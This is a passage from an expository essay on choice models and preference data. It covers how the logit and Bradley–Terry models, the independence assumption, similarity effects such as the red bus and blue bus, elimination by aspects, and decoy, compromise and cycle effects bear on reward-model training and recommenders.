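Sorting by score only works if all picks are equally valuable. Suppose a shop can show a $10 item with an exp(v) of 1, a $1 item with an exp(v) of 5, or both, and buying nothing has an exp(v) of 1. Customers prefer the $1 item, but the shop earns an average of $5.00 per visitor by showing only the $10 item and $2.14 by showing both. The shop can still use the logit scores to calculate the expected revenue from any set, but it has to take prices into account.

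Logit scores are also easy to fit. If each item has its own score, a program minimizing the total penalty can't get stuck in a local minimum. Where the penalty is lowest, the model's predicted number of picks for each item equals the actual number. If a neural network produces the scores, the program could get stuck, but the choice probabilities still take little computation.

Models that let the random parts of utility be correlated are much harder to work with. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, judged a version with normal random terms impractical for standard fitting methods when people had more than four options. Computers are much faster now, but Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, still found few guarantees for learning such models. They list among the logit model's advantages that it is easy to calculate and can be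 learned from pairs. These are good reasons to try the logit model first, but they aren't evidence that people choose that way. McFadden also warned that a formula based only on items' average scores, and not their similarity, can't avoid the restrictions of a fixed order.

### Why pairwise comparisons hide the assumption

Testing IIA requires at least two different sets that both contain items a and b. If annotators compare only two responses at a time, the only such set is the pair itself, so no one can observe whether a third response would change the odds of choosing a over b. According to a Purdue University lecture on logit models, a model with only two outcomes "can never have an IIA violation". A good fit to pairwise data therefore doesn't show that IIA would hold in larger sets.

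Choices between pairs can also conflict with a single score for each item. In the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of choosing A over C equal the odds of choosing A over B times the odds of choosing B over C. In the gambling experiment by Mellers and others, people chose A over B 59 percent of the time and B over C 72 percent of the time. From these figures, the model predicts that they would choose A over C 79 percent of the time, but they did so only 51 percent of the time. Finding such a conflict requires each item to appear in at least two comparisons, but a response in reward-model data typically appears in one.

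Some developers show annotators more than two responses at once, but then discard the information about which responses were shown together. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, annotators ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. The researchers trained the reward model on every pair from each ranking, which gives 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. The pairs for each prompt all come from one ranking, so they cannot form a cycle, and no pair appears a second time alongside different responses.

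Pairs from the same prompt are also strongly correlated, and Lambert explains that mixing them randomly into the training data made the reward model overfit. The researchers instead processed all pairs from a prompt together and averaged their penalties. This kept prompts with many responses from dominating training, but the reward model still received no information about the other responses the annotator had seen.

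Developers also build pairs by generating N responses, having a person or program pick the best, and pairing it with one of the rejected responses. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar show in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) that such pairs generally don't follow the Bradley–Terry formula, even if every response has a true score and the judge always picks the best one. The better response then wins every recorded pair, but the formula always gives the worse one some chance of winning. If the size of the scores is limited, the fitted ranking still comes close to the true ranking as N grows. This result assumes that a true ranking exists, so it doesn't cover inconsistent preferences.

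Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that pairwise choices cannot reveal how utilities are correlated, so collecting more of them would not fill every gap. The problem can appear when developers change the format of the choices. In an experiment by Xu and colleagues, a reward model trained on choices from four responses favored the less popular kind of response.

### When a consistent model is good enough

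Sun and colleagues defend reward models by arguing that they only need to rank responses correctly. A model that predicts an 80 percent preference when the true figure is 65 percent will still pick the right response. They show that developers can replace the Bradley–Terry model with an ordinary classifier that takes one response at a time and predicts whether annotators chose it. This removes the logit formula but still gives each response a single score. Their argument also assumes that a true score exists, so it covers models that get the probabilities wrong, but not preferences that have no consistent order.

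A single order can still be good enough if the reversals don't affect the decision. A recommender that shows the ten best films will show the same ten even if the two worst films in the catalog swap places from set to set. In the camera shop, the reversals do affect the decision, because they involve Nikon, which belongs in the best set, and the generic camera, which does not.

The developer must also use only the order of the scores. Pukdee and colleagues derive an exact formula for a simplified version of their setting, where the rejected response is a separate random draw. When the pool of possible responses is large, a response that beats a share u of the pool gets a score of (N − 1) log u, plus a constant. The gap between a response that beats 90 percent of the pool and one that beats 50 percent is 0.59 if N is 2 and 4.1 if N is 8. A program that picks the highest-scoring response from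 a list makes the same choice either way. But reinforcement learning with a drift penalty of β = 1 would multiply the odds of the better response over the other by 1.8 if N is 2 and by 61 if N is 8.

If people have no consistent order, the fitted ranking can depend on which comparisons the developer collects. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) that fitting a Bradley–Terry model to such data gives the closest available approximation, with more weight on pairs that appear more often. For the three gambles, if people compare each pair equally often, the fitted scores put B first, because B wins 113 comparisons for every 110 that A wins. If they compare A with B twice as often as the other pairs, A moves into first place, although nobody's preferences have changed.

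The comparisons should therefore resemble the choices the developer will use the scores for. This is easier for a chatbot that shows one response at a time than for a recommendation page, where every item appears alongside others.

Even a small departure from the assumed formula can make an algorithm choose badly. Yang, Sen and Sanghavi studied C2UCB, a set-choosing algorithm that calculates each item's expected reward as a weighted sum of its features. They constructed cases in which the true rewards differ from the formula by an amount that may depend on the set but is never more than a tiny ε. The algorithm keeps choosing bad sets in these cases, and over T rounds with k items each it loses kT/2 in reward, however small ε is. These are worst cases, and the researchers found that widening the algorithm's margin of uncertainty to allow for the misfit remedies the problem. In a test on movie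 ratings, the modified algorithm did slightly better than C2UCB on the original task and much better when there was a small misfit.

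## How similar items take choices from each other

The best-known objection to the logit model concerns near-duplicates. The economist Gérard Debreu raised it in his 1960 review of the book that introduced Luce's choice axiom. In Debreu's example, a person chooses between a Debussy quartet and Beethoven's Eighth Symphony, then chooses again when the options also include the same symphony under a different conductor.

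Suppose a listener picks the Debussy quartet over either recording of the Beethoven symphony 60 percent of the time and doesn't care who conducts. The odds are 3 to 2 in favor of the quartet against each recording, and under IIA they stay at 3 to 2 when all three are on offer. The quartet's share then drops to 3/7, or 43 percent, so a listener who usually prefers the quartet would usually buy the symphony, only because the shop stocks two recordings of it. The quartet would more plausibly keep its 60 percent, with the two recordings getting 20 percent each.

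Later authors mostly tell the story with buses, and some credit Debreu with that version too. In that version, a new bus takes passengers mainly from the old bus, which is a substitution effect. *Behavioral Foundations of Nested Stochastic Choice and Nested Logit* (Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2021) uses the psychologists' name for this, the similarity effect. *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2014) gives the econometricians' name, the duplicates problem.

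### The red bus and the blue bus

In *Nested logit*, Bierlaire considers a car and a bus that take equally long to reach work, and a logit model whose scores depend only on travel time. The two scores are equal, so the model predicts that half of the commuters drive and half take the bus. The bus company then paints half of its red buses blue. TU Berlin's *Discussion of modeling assumptions* specifies that the red and blue buses offer exactly the same service. The model now has three items with equal scores, so it predicts that a third of commuters will choose each. This means it predicts that one driver in three will switch to the bus after the repainting. With ten colors of bus, the car's predicted share would fall to 9 percent.

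Common sense suggests that half of the commuters still drive and a quarter take each color of bus. No set of scores can reproduce these shares. The car and the red bus tie when they are the only options, so they need equal scores, and the two buses also need equal scores. In the logit model and any other model with simple scalability, items with equal scores get equal shares in every set.

With an even split, the car only moves from a tie into the lead. If 60 percent of commuters are bus riders and 40 percent are drivers, the ranking reverses:

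| Items on offer | Red bus | Blue bus | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red bus and car | 60% | – | 40% |
| Both buses and car | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Both buses and car, as a logit model predicts from the first row | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25% |

Either bus beats the car when it is the only bus running. When both run, the car is the most popular option, and a reward model trained on such three-way choices would score the car highest. Gul and colleagues give a version with three buses and a train. Each bus beats the train 60 to 40 when it is the only bus, but gets only 20 percent of choices when all three buses run.

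If a share p of commuters ride the bus, split equally among n colors, and the rest drive, the car is more popular than any single color of bus once n is larger than p / (1 − p). This takes two colors when 60 percent of commuters ride the bus, four when 75 percent do, and ten when 90 percent do.

These comparisons involve sets of different sizes, but the reversal also occurs when all sets have the same size, as the definition of strong consistent preferences requires. For example, a travel app might always show three options to users who book nothing if their usual kind of transport is missing. A red bus shown with a unicycle and a rowing boat, which nobody wants, gets 60 percent of users, and a car in its place would get 40 percent. If the red bus is shown with a blue bus and a unicycle, it gets 30 percent, but a car in its place would still get 40 percent. No ordering of the red bus and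 the car satisfies the definition's first clause in both cases. If the app had only two slots and filled them with the winners of one-on-one comparisons, it would show two buses and serve 60 percent of its users, whereas a bus and a car would serve all of them.

### People who differ but never waver

The simplest explanation for the 60/40 example is that 60 out of 100 commuters rank both buses above the car and don't care about the color, while the other 40 rank the car first. When only the red bus runs, all 60 bus riders take it. When the blue bus starts running, the drivers have no reason to change, and the bus riders board whichever bus comes first. The red bus loses 30 passengers, all to the blue bus.

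Xu and colleagues apply the same reasoning to text. Their items are the messages "dog", "cat" and "feline", each a guess at a person's favorite pet. If the logit scores are equal, the model predicts an even split between "dog" and "cat", and a third for each message once "feline" is available. They compare this with what they call a dichotomy model, which has two types of people, dog lovers and cat lovers. Each type gets a reward of 1 from any message in its own category and 0 from the rest, and picks at random among equally good messages. If the two types are equally common, adding "feline" leaves the share for "dog" at half, and "cat" and "feline" get a quarter each.

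Xu and colleagues conclude that human preferences for text violate IIA, because almost any message has others that are nearly equivalent to it. This conclusion depends on people preferring different meanings and not caring about the wording. Suppose instead that people had no settled preference between the meanings and reacted to each wording separately, with reactions to "cat" and "feline" no more alike than reactions to "cat" and "dog". Some people who would otherwise have picked "dog" would then pick a second cat message, and a prediction of one third each could be right. Similarly, a second bus would attract some drivers if it left half an hour after the first, but not if it differed only in color. Exact duplicates are an extreme case, and most similar items probably fall between the two predictions.

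No individual commuter's preferences need be inconsistent in the 60/40 example. Every commuter has one ranking and follows it in every set, as the customers did in the variant of the camera shop. The inconsistency is in the aggregate, because the statement that commuters prefer the bus to the car describes a total, and that total depends on how many items the riders are split among.

Elections with one vote per person have the same problem. Two candidates who appeal to the same 60 percent of voters can both lose to a candidate whom only 40 percent support, without any voter changing their mind. If the commuters gave full rankings, 60 percent would place the red bus above the car whether or not the blue bus was running, but a record of single choices loses this information.

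An individual commuter would be inconsistent if, with unchanged tastes, they took the red bus when it was the only bus but drove when both were running. The shares in the table can arise without any such commuters, but they don't rule them out, since commuters who switch in opposite directions cancel out in the totals.

### One person whose likings move together

The same shares can come from a single commuter. Both buses appeal to her more on mornings when she wants to read on the way to work, and less when she wants to choose her departure time. If she prefers a bus on 60 mornings out of 100 and doesn't care about the color, she will take each bus about 30 times and the car 40 times.

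In a random utility model, this means the random terms of the two buses are correlated. Batley and Daly (2006) explain in *On the equivalence between elimination-by-aspects and generalised extreme value models of choice* that these models originally described one individual who chooses repeatedly. McFadden reinterpreted them as describing a population with different tastes, in which each person chooses once, and argued that the two interpretations are formally equivalent. A choice probability of 0.60 can therefore mean that 60 of 100 people choose an option, or that one person chooses it on 60 of 100 mornings.

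Correlation also covers the middle ground between exact duplicates and unrelated items. Suppose the utilities of the car and the two buses follow normal distributions with equal averages and equal spreads. Let the car's utility be independent of the buses' utilities, and let ρ be the correlation between the two buses. The commuter drives when the car's utility exceeds both of theirs. The car's leads over the two buses have a correlation of (1 + ρ)/2, and the standard formula for the chance that two such normal variables are both positive gives

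P(car | both buses and car) = 1/4 + arcsin((1 + ρ)/2) / (2π)

| Correlation between the buses | Car | Each bus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.5 | 38.5% | 30.8% |
| 0.9 | 44.9% | 27.5% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 25.0% |

The logit prediction of one third each is right when the buses have nothing in common. As the buses become more similar, the shares move toward the common-sense prediction, but they reach it only when the buses are interchangeable. At a correlation of 0.9, the second bus still takes some commuters from the car.

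In every row of the table, choices between any two items split evenly when the third is absent. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues use this special case to show why no number of pairwise comparisons can reveal the correlation. They also prove that choices from sets of three are enough to recover the correlation when the random terms are normal. In this example, an analyst who saw the car get 38.5 percent of choices against two buses could infer a correlation of 0.5.

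Reversals require more similarity than violations of IIA do. If either bus alone would beat the car by 60 to 40, the same kind of calculation shows that the car leads both when all three are offered only if ρ is above about 0.82. Two films from the same genre could easily take viewers from each other at a lower correlation, which would distort the shares without changing the ranking.

Real populations probably combine differences between people with changes of mood. In John Hey's experiment with gambles, nobody repeated every choice from the first session in the second. Rieskamp and colleagues report that rates of inconsistency ranged from 1 percent for some participants to 21 percent for others. The experiment is evidence against assuming either that every person has a fixed ranking or that everyone's preferences vary in the same way. It doesn't show how strongly likings for similar items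 move together, because the gambles were not look-alikes.

### Elimination by aspects

So far, the chooser has compared the total appeal of the items. Tversky proposed a different process in 1972, called elimination by aspects. An aspect is something that an item either has or lacks, such as an automatic transmission in a car. A quantity such as price enters as a threshold, for example "costs less than $20,000". Each aspect x has a weight u(x) that reflects how much the person values it. The choice then proceeds in steps:

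1. The person picks one aspect at random, with a probability proportional to its weight.
2. The person discards every item that lacks this aspect.
3. If more than one item is left, the person repeats the process with those items, ignoring any aspect that they all share.

Batley and Daly give the formula for the resulting choice probabilities, which in the notation used here is

P(a|S) = sum over the aspects x of item a of [u(x) / U_S] × P(a|S_x)

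U_S is the total weight of all the aspects in the set S, except those that every item in S shares, and S_x is the set of items in S that have aspect x. The formula is recursive because choosing from S_x works the same way as choosing from S.

In Tversky's example, two travel agencies each offer a tour of Europe (E1 and E2) and a tour of the Far East (F1 and F2), where the number identifies the agency. The customer finds the two destinations equally attractive and has no preference between the agencies. For illustration, suppose each destination has a weight of 4 and each agency a weight of 1. The customer is then equally likely to choose either tour from any pair, and each tour has a 25 percent chance when all four are offered.

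Now suppose that the second agency withdraws its Far East tour. Three tours remain, and the weights of their aspects add up to 10.

| First aspect picked | Chance | Tours left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 40% | E1, E2 | 20% each |
| Far East | 40% | F1 | 40% for F1 |
| Agency 1 | 10% | E1, F1 | 5% each |
| Agency 2 | 10% | E2 | 10% for E2 |

The totals are 45 percent for F1, 30 percent for E2 and 25 percent for E1. Of F2's 25 points, 20 go to F1, the other Far East tour, and 5 go to E2, the other tour from the same agency. E1, which had nothing in common with F2, gains nothing. A logit model would give each of the three remaining tours a third.

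Merging duplicates into groups would not fully solve the problem here, because E1 resembles E2 in its destination and F1 in its agency. An example from Gul and colleagues shows the overlap more clearly. One airline flies to two destinations, and two smaller airlines each fly to a different one of them, so the small airlines duplicate the large one only when taken together. A traveler who likes both destinations equally and doesn't care about the airline picks the large airline 75 percent of the time against either small one, and 50 percent of the time against both. A logit model fitted to the pairwise choices predicts 60 percent when all three are available.

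Gul and colleagues also argue that similarity depends on the person choosing and can't be determined from the items alone. If commuters cared only about color, a red bus would compete with a red car and not with a blue bus. The researchers therefore define two items as duplicates if swapping one for the other, in any set, leaves the choice probabilities of the other items unchanged. A developer who measures similarity by comparing product descriptions or the text of responses may thus group together items that users treat as quite different.

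### Look-alikes that people don't tell apart

Two items on a web page can also divide clicks because the visitor doesn't notice that they are separate items. In product search, for example, several sellers often list the same product, such as a pair of headphones, with the same photograph. A visitor who wants to look at the headphones clicks on one of the listings. This click is evidence that the visitor prefers the headphones to the other products on the page, but not that they prefer that listing to the other listings for the headphones.

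The way the two headphone listings divide their clicks can then depend on the layout. Suppose 60 of 100 visitors want the headphones and 40 want a speaker. If the upper listing gets three quarters of the headphone clicks, it gets 45, the lower listing gets 15 and the speaker gets 40. Swapping the positions of the two listings would swap their counts, so the listing that ranked above the speaker would fall below it and the other would rise above it.

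Equal clicks don't imply equal value either. One seller might offer a two-year warranty that visitors see only after clicking. The two listings could still get 30 clicks each, although all 60 visitors would choose the one with the warranty if they knew about it. By contrast, a bus rider who sees both colors and doesn't care has compared them and values them equally.

### What shares can and cannot reveal

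Shares from several choice sets can reveal which items people treat as similar. Kovach and Tserenjigmid call two items categorically similar if the ratio of their choice probabilities stays the same regardless of which other items are available. The two buses are categorically similar because they get equal shares with or without the car. The red bus and the car are not, because their ratio falls from 1.5 to 0.75 when the blue bus is added. The nested logit model is based on this idea. It sorts items into groups and applies one logit formula to the groups and another within each group. Real shares contain sampling error, so the researchers look for the grouping that comes closest to satisfying the condition.

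Shares generally don't show why items behave as if they were similar. The figures in the 60/40 table could come from 60 riders and 40 drivers with fixed rankings, from identical commuters who are each in the mood for a bus on 60 percent of mornings, or from commuters who first pick "bus" or "car" with weights of 3 and 2 and then pick a color at random. All three explanations give the same choice probability for every item in every set, so collecting more shares would not distinguish them.

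The same problem arises with similar items other than buses. Gul and colleagues study attribute rules, in which a person first picks an attribute according to its value and then picks one of the items that have it. They prove that every attribute rule is a random utility model, and that attribute rules can approximate any random utility model. *Relation Between EBA and Nested Logit Models* (Kohli and Jedidi, 2017) compares the nested logit model with preference trees, a form of elimination by aspects in which the aspects are arranged in a tree. With suitable weights, the two models give identical choice probabilities, even though nested logit describes a person who maximizes utility and a preference tree describes a person who eliminates items.

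Shares can still rule out some explanations. Batley and Daly list properties that Tversky proved for elimination by aspects, including regularity and the multiplicative inequality. The multiplicative inequality requires an item's share in a set of three to be at least the product of its shares in the two pairs that include it. The red bus gets 60 percent against the car and 50 percent against the blue bus, so its share among all three can't be below 30 percent. Its share in the table is exactly 30 percent, so exact duplicates compete as severely as elimination by aspects allows. A share of 20 percent would refute elimination by aspects but could still fit some random utility model.

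Repeated choices by the same people can separate fixed rankings from changing moods. Suppose 60 percent of commuters take the red bus and 40 percent drive on each of two days, far enough apart for their moods to be unrelated. If everyone has a fixed ranking, everyone makes the same choice twice. If each commuter's mood instead gives a 60 percent chance of taking the bus each day, 36 percent take the bus both times and 16 percent drive both times, so only 52 percent repeat their choice. Which case is closer to the truth determines what data a recommender needs. If rankings are fixed, it can use past choices to decide what to offer each user. If moods change, past choices don't show what a user wants today, so the recommender needs information about the moment, such as the time of day or what the user has just searched for.

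To detect elimination by aspects, researchers need evidence about how people reach their choices. Batley and Daly write that when two models predict the same probabilities, researchers must use experiments that don't rely on those probabilities. An experimenter could hide each tour's destination, agency and price until the customer clicks on them. Someone who eliminates by aspects should check one feature across all the tours and then ignore the tours that fail, while someone who forms an overall judgment of each tour should look at most of its features. The page layout may also affect the order of clicks, so the experimenter should vary the layout.

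Variation in prices and other measured features also helps somewhat. Kohli and Jedidi show that when such features affect the items' utilities, a simple preference tree no longer corresponds to a simple nested logit model, so researchers can compare how well the two fit. A better fit supports one model over the other, but a more complicated version of the worse-fitting model could match the same data.

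A shop can test whether visitors fail to tell two listings apart by changing what the listings display while keeping the products and their positions the same. For example, it can show the warranty next to the photograph. If most of the 60 headphone clicks then move to the listing with the warranty, visitors were not indifferent when they split evenly before. If the clicks stay evenly divided, visitors probably don't care about the warranty, and the shop could merge the two listings and use the free slot for something else.

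## How decoys, extreme options and the menu itself change rankings

Similar items compete, so a second bus takes most of its passengers from the first. In some experiments, however, adding an item has led people to choose the item it most resembles more often. Two items can also swap ranks because one has become the middle option, or because the display includes a third item that nobody can buy. These context effects are harder to explain than substitution, because a population of people with fixed rankings can't produce all of them.

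### The attraction effect

Suppose a shop sells two six-packs of beer. One costs $1.80 and has a quality rating of 50 out of 100, and the other costs $2.60 and is rated 70. The shop then adds a third that also costs $1.80 but is rated 40. The new beer is clearly worse than the first but not clearly worse than the second, which costs more. Researchers call the new item the decoy, the item that is clearly better than it the target, and the remaining item the competitor. The attraction effect occurs when adding the decoy makes people more likely to choose the target.

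The beer example comes from the experiment that introduced the effect. In *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, film, and television sets, each described by two attributes. In 18 of 24 comparisons between students who saw a decoy and students who didn't, the target did better with the decoy, and its share rose by 9.2 percentage points on average. In one comparison, car A got 44 percent of choices against car B alone and 66 percent when the set also included a decoy inferior to A, so the ranking of the two cars reversed. Only 33 to 40 students saw each decoy, so any single comparison is imprecise.

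Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again without the decoys. The targets won 53 percent of these students' choices, down from 56 percent with the decoys present. Huber and colleagues thought the effect was smaller here because many students repeated their earlier choices. Students switched between target and competitor 109 times, and 69 of those switches were in the direction of the attraction effect. The decoys won only 2 percent of choices.

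A decoy that almost nobody wants may affect choices by changing how large the differences between the other items look. The two original beers are 20 quality points apart, and a decoy rated 40 stretches the range to 30 points, which may make the target's disadvantage seem smaller. Decoys of this kind raised the target's share by about 13 percentage points. But decoys that stretched the range twice as far worked no better, so the range can't be the whole explanation. Another possible explanation is that people look for an easy comparison, and the only easy one in the set is between the target and the decoy.

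Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, proposed that the decoy gives people a reason they can defend. People may disagree about whether a car's ride matters more than its mileage, but nobody can dispute that the target is better than the decoy. He had 372 marketing students choose among cars and other products, and told about half of them that the class would evaluate their choices. The attraction effect was on average 17 points larger in that half. These are the car results for all the students:

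| Cars on offer | Smoother car | More economical car |
|---|---|---|
| The two cars alone | 39% | 61% |
| With a decoy inferior to the smoother car | 62% | 33% |
| With a decoy inferior to the more economical car | 23% | 76% |

The last two rows are both sets of three, so the definition of strong consistent preferences applies to them. Under its second clause, no other item in the set can gain share when a better item replaces a worse one. Replacing either decoy with the other raises one car's share by more than 35 points, so the clause is violated whichever decoy ranks higher. The same argument rules out a consistent ordering for the beers in Simonson's experiment, even though the better beer was ahead in every set.

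### Why random utility models cannot produce it

Every random utility model satisfies regularity, so adding a decoy can't raise the target's choice probability. This is because anyone who likes an item best in the larger set also likes it best in any smaller set that contains it. This holds for any distribution of utilities, however strongly they are correlated.

The proof, applied to the two cars in the 1982 experiment, shows how the attraction effect differs from substitution. Suppose 100 buyers have fixed rankings, with 44 preferring car A and 56 preferring car B. When the decoy is added, those 56 can stay with B or take the decoy, but none has a reason to switch to A. For A to reach 66 percent, at least 22 people must choose B from the pair and A from the larger set. In the bus example, by contrast, the overall ranking reversed although no commuter had changed their mind.

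The proof doesn't apply if buyers who like A and B equally break the tie differently when the decoy is present. It also doesn't apply if the decoy changes what people think of the other items, because the utilities could then have different distributions in the two sets.

Dominated items cause a separate problem for models with one score per item, as Huber and colleagues point out. If nobody ever picks the decoy over the target, the logit formula requires the decoy's score to be infinitely far below the target's. But if some people would pick the decoy over the competitor, and some would pick the competitor over the target, both of those score gaps are finite, so the gap between the decoy and the target must be finite too. Elimination by aspects avoids this problem because a dominated item has no advantage that could lead someone to choose it over the item that dominates it. But the model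 still obeys regularity, so it can't explain why adding the decoy increases the target's share.

### The compromise effect

The compromise effect is a rise in an item's share when it becomes the middle option, even if it isn't clearly better than anything else on offer. Simonson tested it with five products, including calculators, where models with more functions were more likely to need repair. One group of students chose among models with 8, 16 and 24 functions, and 48 percent took the one with 16. When another group chose among models with 16, 24 and 32 functions, only 26 percent took the 16-function model, while 45 percent took the one with 24. Across the five products, an item's share was on average 17.5 percentage points higher when it was in the middle, and the difference was statistically significant in 9 of 11 cases.

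These figures don't violate regularity, because the two sets of calculators contain different items. A random utility model could reproduce them, but only if many buyers had very strange preferences. Everyone who takes the 16-function model from the first set prefers it to the 24-function model. At least 22 percent of buyers must take the 16-function model from the first set but not from the second. Since they prefer it to the 24-function model, they must take the 32-function model from the second set. So at least 22 of the 29 percent who chose the 32-function model would have to rank it first, the 16-function model second and the 24-function model last. A more likely explanation is that many students were unsure how to weigh functions against repairs and chose the middle option.

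Simonson also used displays with an item that students could see but not choose. They could pick a calculator battery that lasted 12 hours with a 2 percent chance of corrosion, or one that lasted 14 hours with a 4 percent chance. When the display also listed an unavailable 10-hour battery with no risk of corrosion, 66 percent picked the 12-hour battery. When the unavailable battery was instead a 16-hour one with a 6 percent risk, 60 percent picked the 14-hour battery. Substitution can't explain the reversal, because nobody could choose the third battery.

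The compromise effect may have a different cause from the attraction effect. Telling students that the class would judge their choices made almost no difference to the compromise effect in this experiment, although it had strengthened the effect in a pilot study. A theory can also explain one effect without explaining the other. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik, 2026) describes a choice rule that produces the attraction effect but can't produce the compromise effect.

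### Tversky's cycles

Experiments on cycles, in which people choose A over B, B over C and C over A, test consistency using only pairs. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) set out to produce such cycles. He designed five gambles whose prizes fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents, while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 and the average payout rose from $1.46 to $1.83. Participants saw each prize as a number but each chance only as the black part of a disc, which made neighboring gambles look about equally likely to win.

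He expected some people to take the larger prize when the chances looked similar and the better chance when the chances looked clearly different. This rule can lead to a cycle, as in his example of an employer who considers intelligence more important than experience but ignores small differences in test scores because the tests are unreliable. Suppose the employer ignores differences under 3 points, and applicants X, Y and Z score 120, 122 and 124, with X the most experienced and Z the least. The employer picks X over Y and Y over Z on experience, but Z over X on intelligence.

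Tversky first screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the 8 whose choices showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose 20 times between every pair of gambles. One student chose the gamble with the larger prize in each pair of neighboring gambles 75 to 85 percent of the time, but chose the $4.00 gamble over the $5.00 one 85 percent of the time. Statistical tests rejected weak stochastic transitivity for five of the eight.

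In a second experiment, 15 of 36 students passed a similar screening and then chose between college applicants described by intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. About 31 percent of the triples of applicants formed cycles, compared with the 20 percent that Tversky estimated for people with transitive preferences who choose somewhat randomly. Afterwards, none of the students realized that their choices had formed cycles, and a few denied it and asked to see the record.

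Because of the screening, these results show that some people reliably make cyclic choices, but not how common such people are. In a separate group of 36 students, 13 showed the pattern with the original gambles, but only 6 did when the chances of winning were further apart.

Cycles and decoy effects are different failures of consistency. A cycle appears in choices between two items at a time, so no third item needs to be present to influence the choice. But if someone's pairwise choices form a cycle, whatever they choose from all three items must contradict at least one of those choices. A decoy effect doesn't imply a cycle, since people can rank every pair transitively and still choose differently when a decoy is added.

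Random utility models can also produce cycles, although they can't produce the attraction effect. If a third of a population ranks three items A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds choose A over B, two thirds B over C, and two thirds C over A. One person whose ranking changes from day to day could show the same pattern. Any single ranking of the five gambles can agree with at most four of the five majority choices in the student's cycle, so if the student's choices came from a changing ranking, the probabilities of those five choices couldn't add up to more than 4. The student's observed proportions add up to 4.10, but with only 20 choices per pair, that is too close to 4 to rule out a changing ranking.

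### Doubts about the attraction effect

For three decades the attraction effect was a standard finding in marketing courses and popular books. In a classroom demonstration that Dan Ariely describes in *Predictably Irrational*, a decoy raised the target's share from 32 to 84 percent. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, failed to reproduce that result and several others, and argued that the effect rarely occurs unless every attribute is given as a number.

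Their evidence comes from 38 studies. When participants saw only tables of numbers, they found an attraction effect in four out of five cases. They found no significant attraction effect in 27 other cases, where participants could judge at least one attribute directly, for instance by tasting a drink, touching a tissue or looking at a photograph of a view.

Most of these comparisons involve different products, so something other than the numbers could explain the results. An experiment with gambles avoids this problem by changing only the display. Participants chose between a 73 percent chance of $12 and a 28 percent chance of $33, and some also saw a decoy, a 28 percent chance of $30.

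| How participants saw the chances | Chose the $33 gamble without the decoy | Chose it with the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| As percentages | 21% | 37% |
| As the shaded part of a wheel | 34% | 35% |

In some studies, adding a decoy made people less likely to choose the target, which Frederick and colleagues call a repulsion effect. When people tasted cherry and grape Kool-Aid, 53 percent chose grape. When they also tasted a watered-down grape drink, only 39 percent chose the normal grape. The economist David Kreps had imagined a similar effect in a 1990 textbook, in which thinking about mediocre French food made excellent French food less appealing. The evidence for repulsion is weaker than the evidence against a general attraction effect. The Kool-Aid result fell just short of statistical significance, and only one of the 27 cases showed a significant repulsion effect. The decoy in that case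 was a bottle labeled "Duck Fart Spring Water", which might put people off spring water for reasons largely unrelated to dominance.

Decoy effects can be unstable, as a test with television sets shows. Among 120 people who saw photographs of the picture quality, a decoy lowered the target's share from 53 to 35 percent. In a web survey of 4,033 people, the decoy lowered the target's share from 24 to 17 percent among the half or so who saw photographs and barely changed it among those who saw numerical ratings. But many people in that survey seemed to answer at random. After the researchers subtracted an estimate of these answers, the decoy had no significant effect with photographs and raised the target's share from 10 to 23 percent with ratings.

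In *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, Yang and Lynn (2014) also had trouble producing the effect. They tried 91 times with 23 kinds of products and obtained only 11 reliable effects.

Huber, Payne and Puto replied in 2014 that many of the failed studies didn't meet the conditions the effect requires. People must not already have a strong preference between the target and the competitor. They must notice that the target is better than the decoy, and they must not find the decoy especially attractive or repellent. They must also roughly agree on how much each attribute matters.

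The reply fits some of the failures well. Many people know whether they like cherry or grape, and a decoy is unlikely to change that. In the study with photographs of hotel rooms, 13 percent of participants chose the decoy, so its inferiority was probably not obvious. The reply doesn't explain the gambles, though. Almost nobody chose the $30 gamble with either display, which suggests that people noticed it was worse, yet the effect disappeared with the wheel. If the reply is right, decoys should also matter much less in practice, because shoppers often have strong preferences and rarely see one product that is plainly worse than another.

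Later researchers have looked for a better predictor of the attraction effect than whether attributes are shown as numbers or pictures. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023) proposes that visual attributes support the effect only if people see them as amounts, as they do a bottle's volume but not its color. The shaded part of a wheel is also an amount, though, so this alone doesn't explain the results with gambles either. In *The Attraction Effect in Perceptual Decision-Making*, Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava attribute the mixed results with visual items to whether the target really dominated the decoy. They base this on four experiments and a reanalysis of earlier data, which included reversed effects when the items formed a triangle on the screen.

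The attraction effect therefore seems to be real but limited in scope. It is most likely when people compare unfamiliar items from a table of numbers, and it is a poor default assumption for films, songs or anything else that people can sample and already have tastes about. The compromise effect, which doesn't need a dominated item, is not part of this dispute.

### Whether such choices are mistakes

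Cyclic preferences can cost money. Someone who owns A but prefers B to A, C to B and A to C might pay a dollar for each exchange, and after three exchanges would own A again and be three dollars poorer. A seller could also exploit decoy effects by adding a poor item beside the most profitable one. Tversky nevertheless doubted that his participants were irrational. Comparing complicated items is hard, and a shortcut that occasionally produces a cycle might still serve people well in most choices. Rieskamp and colleagues likewise note that consistency is a poor test of rationality if people can reach their goals without it.

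#### Menus that carry information

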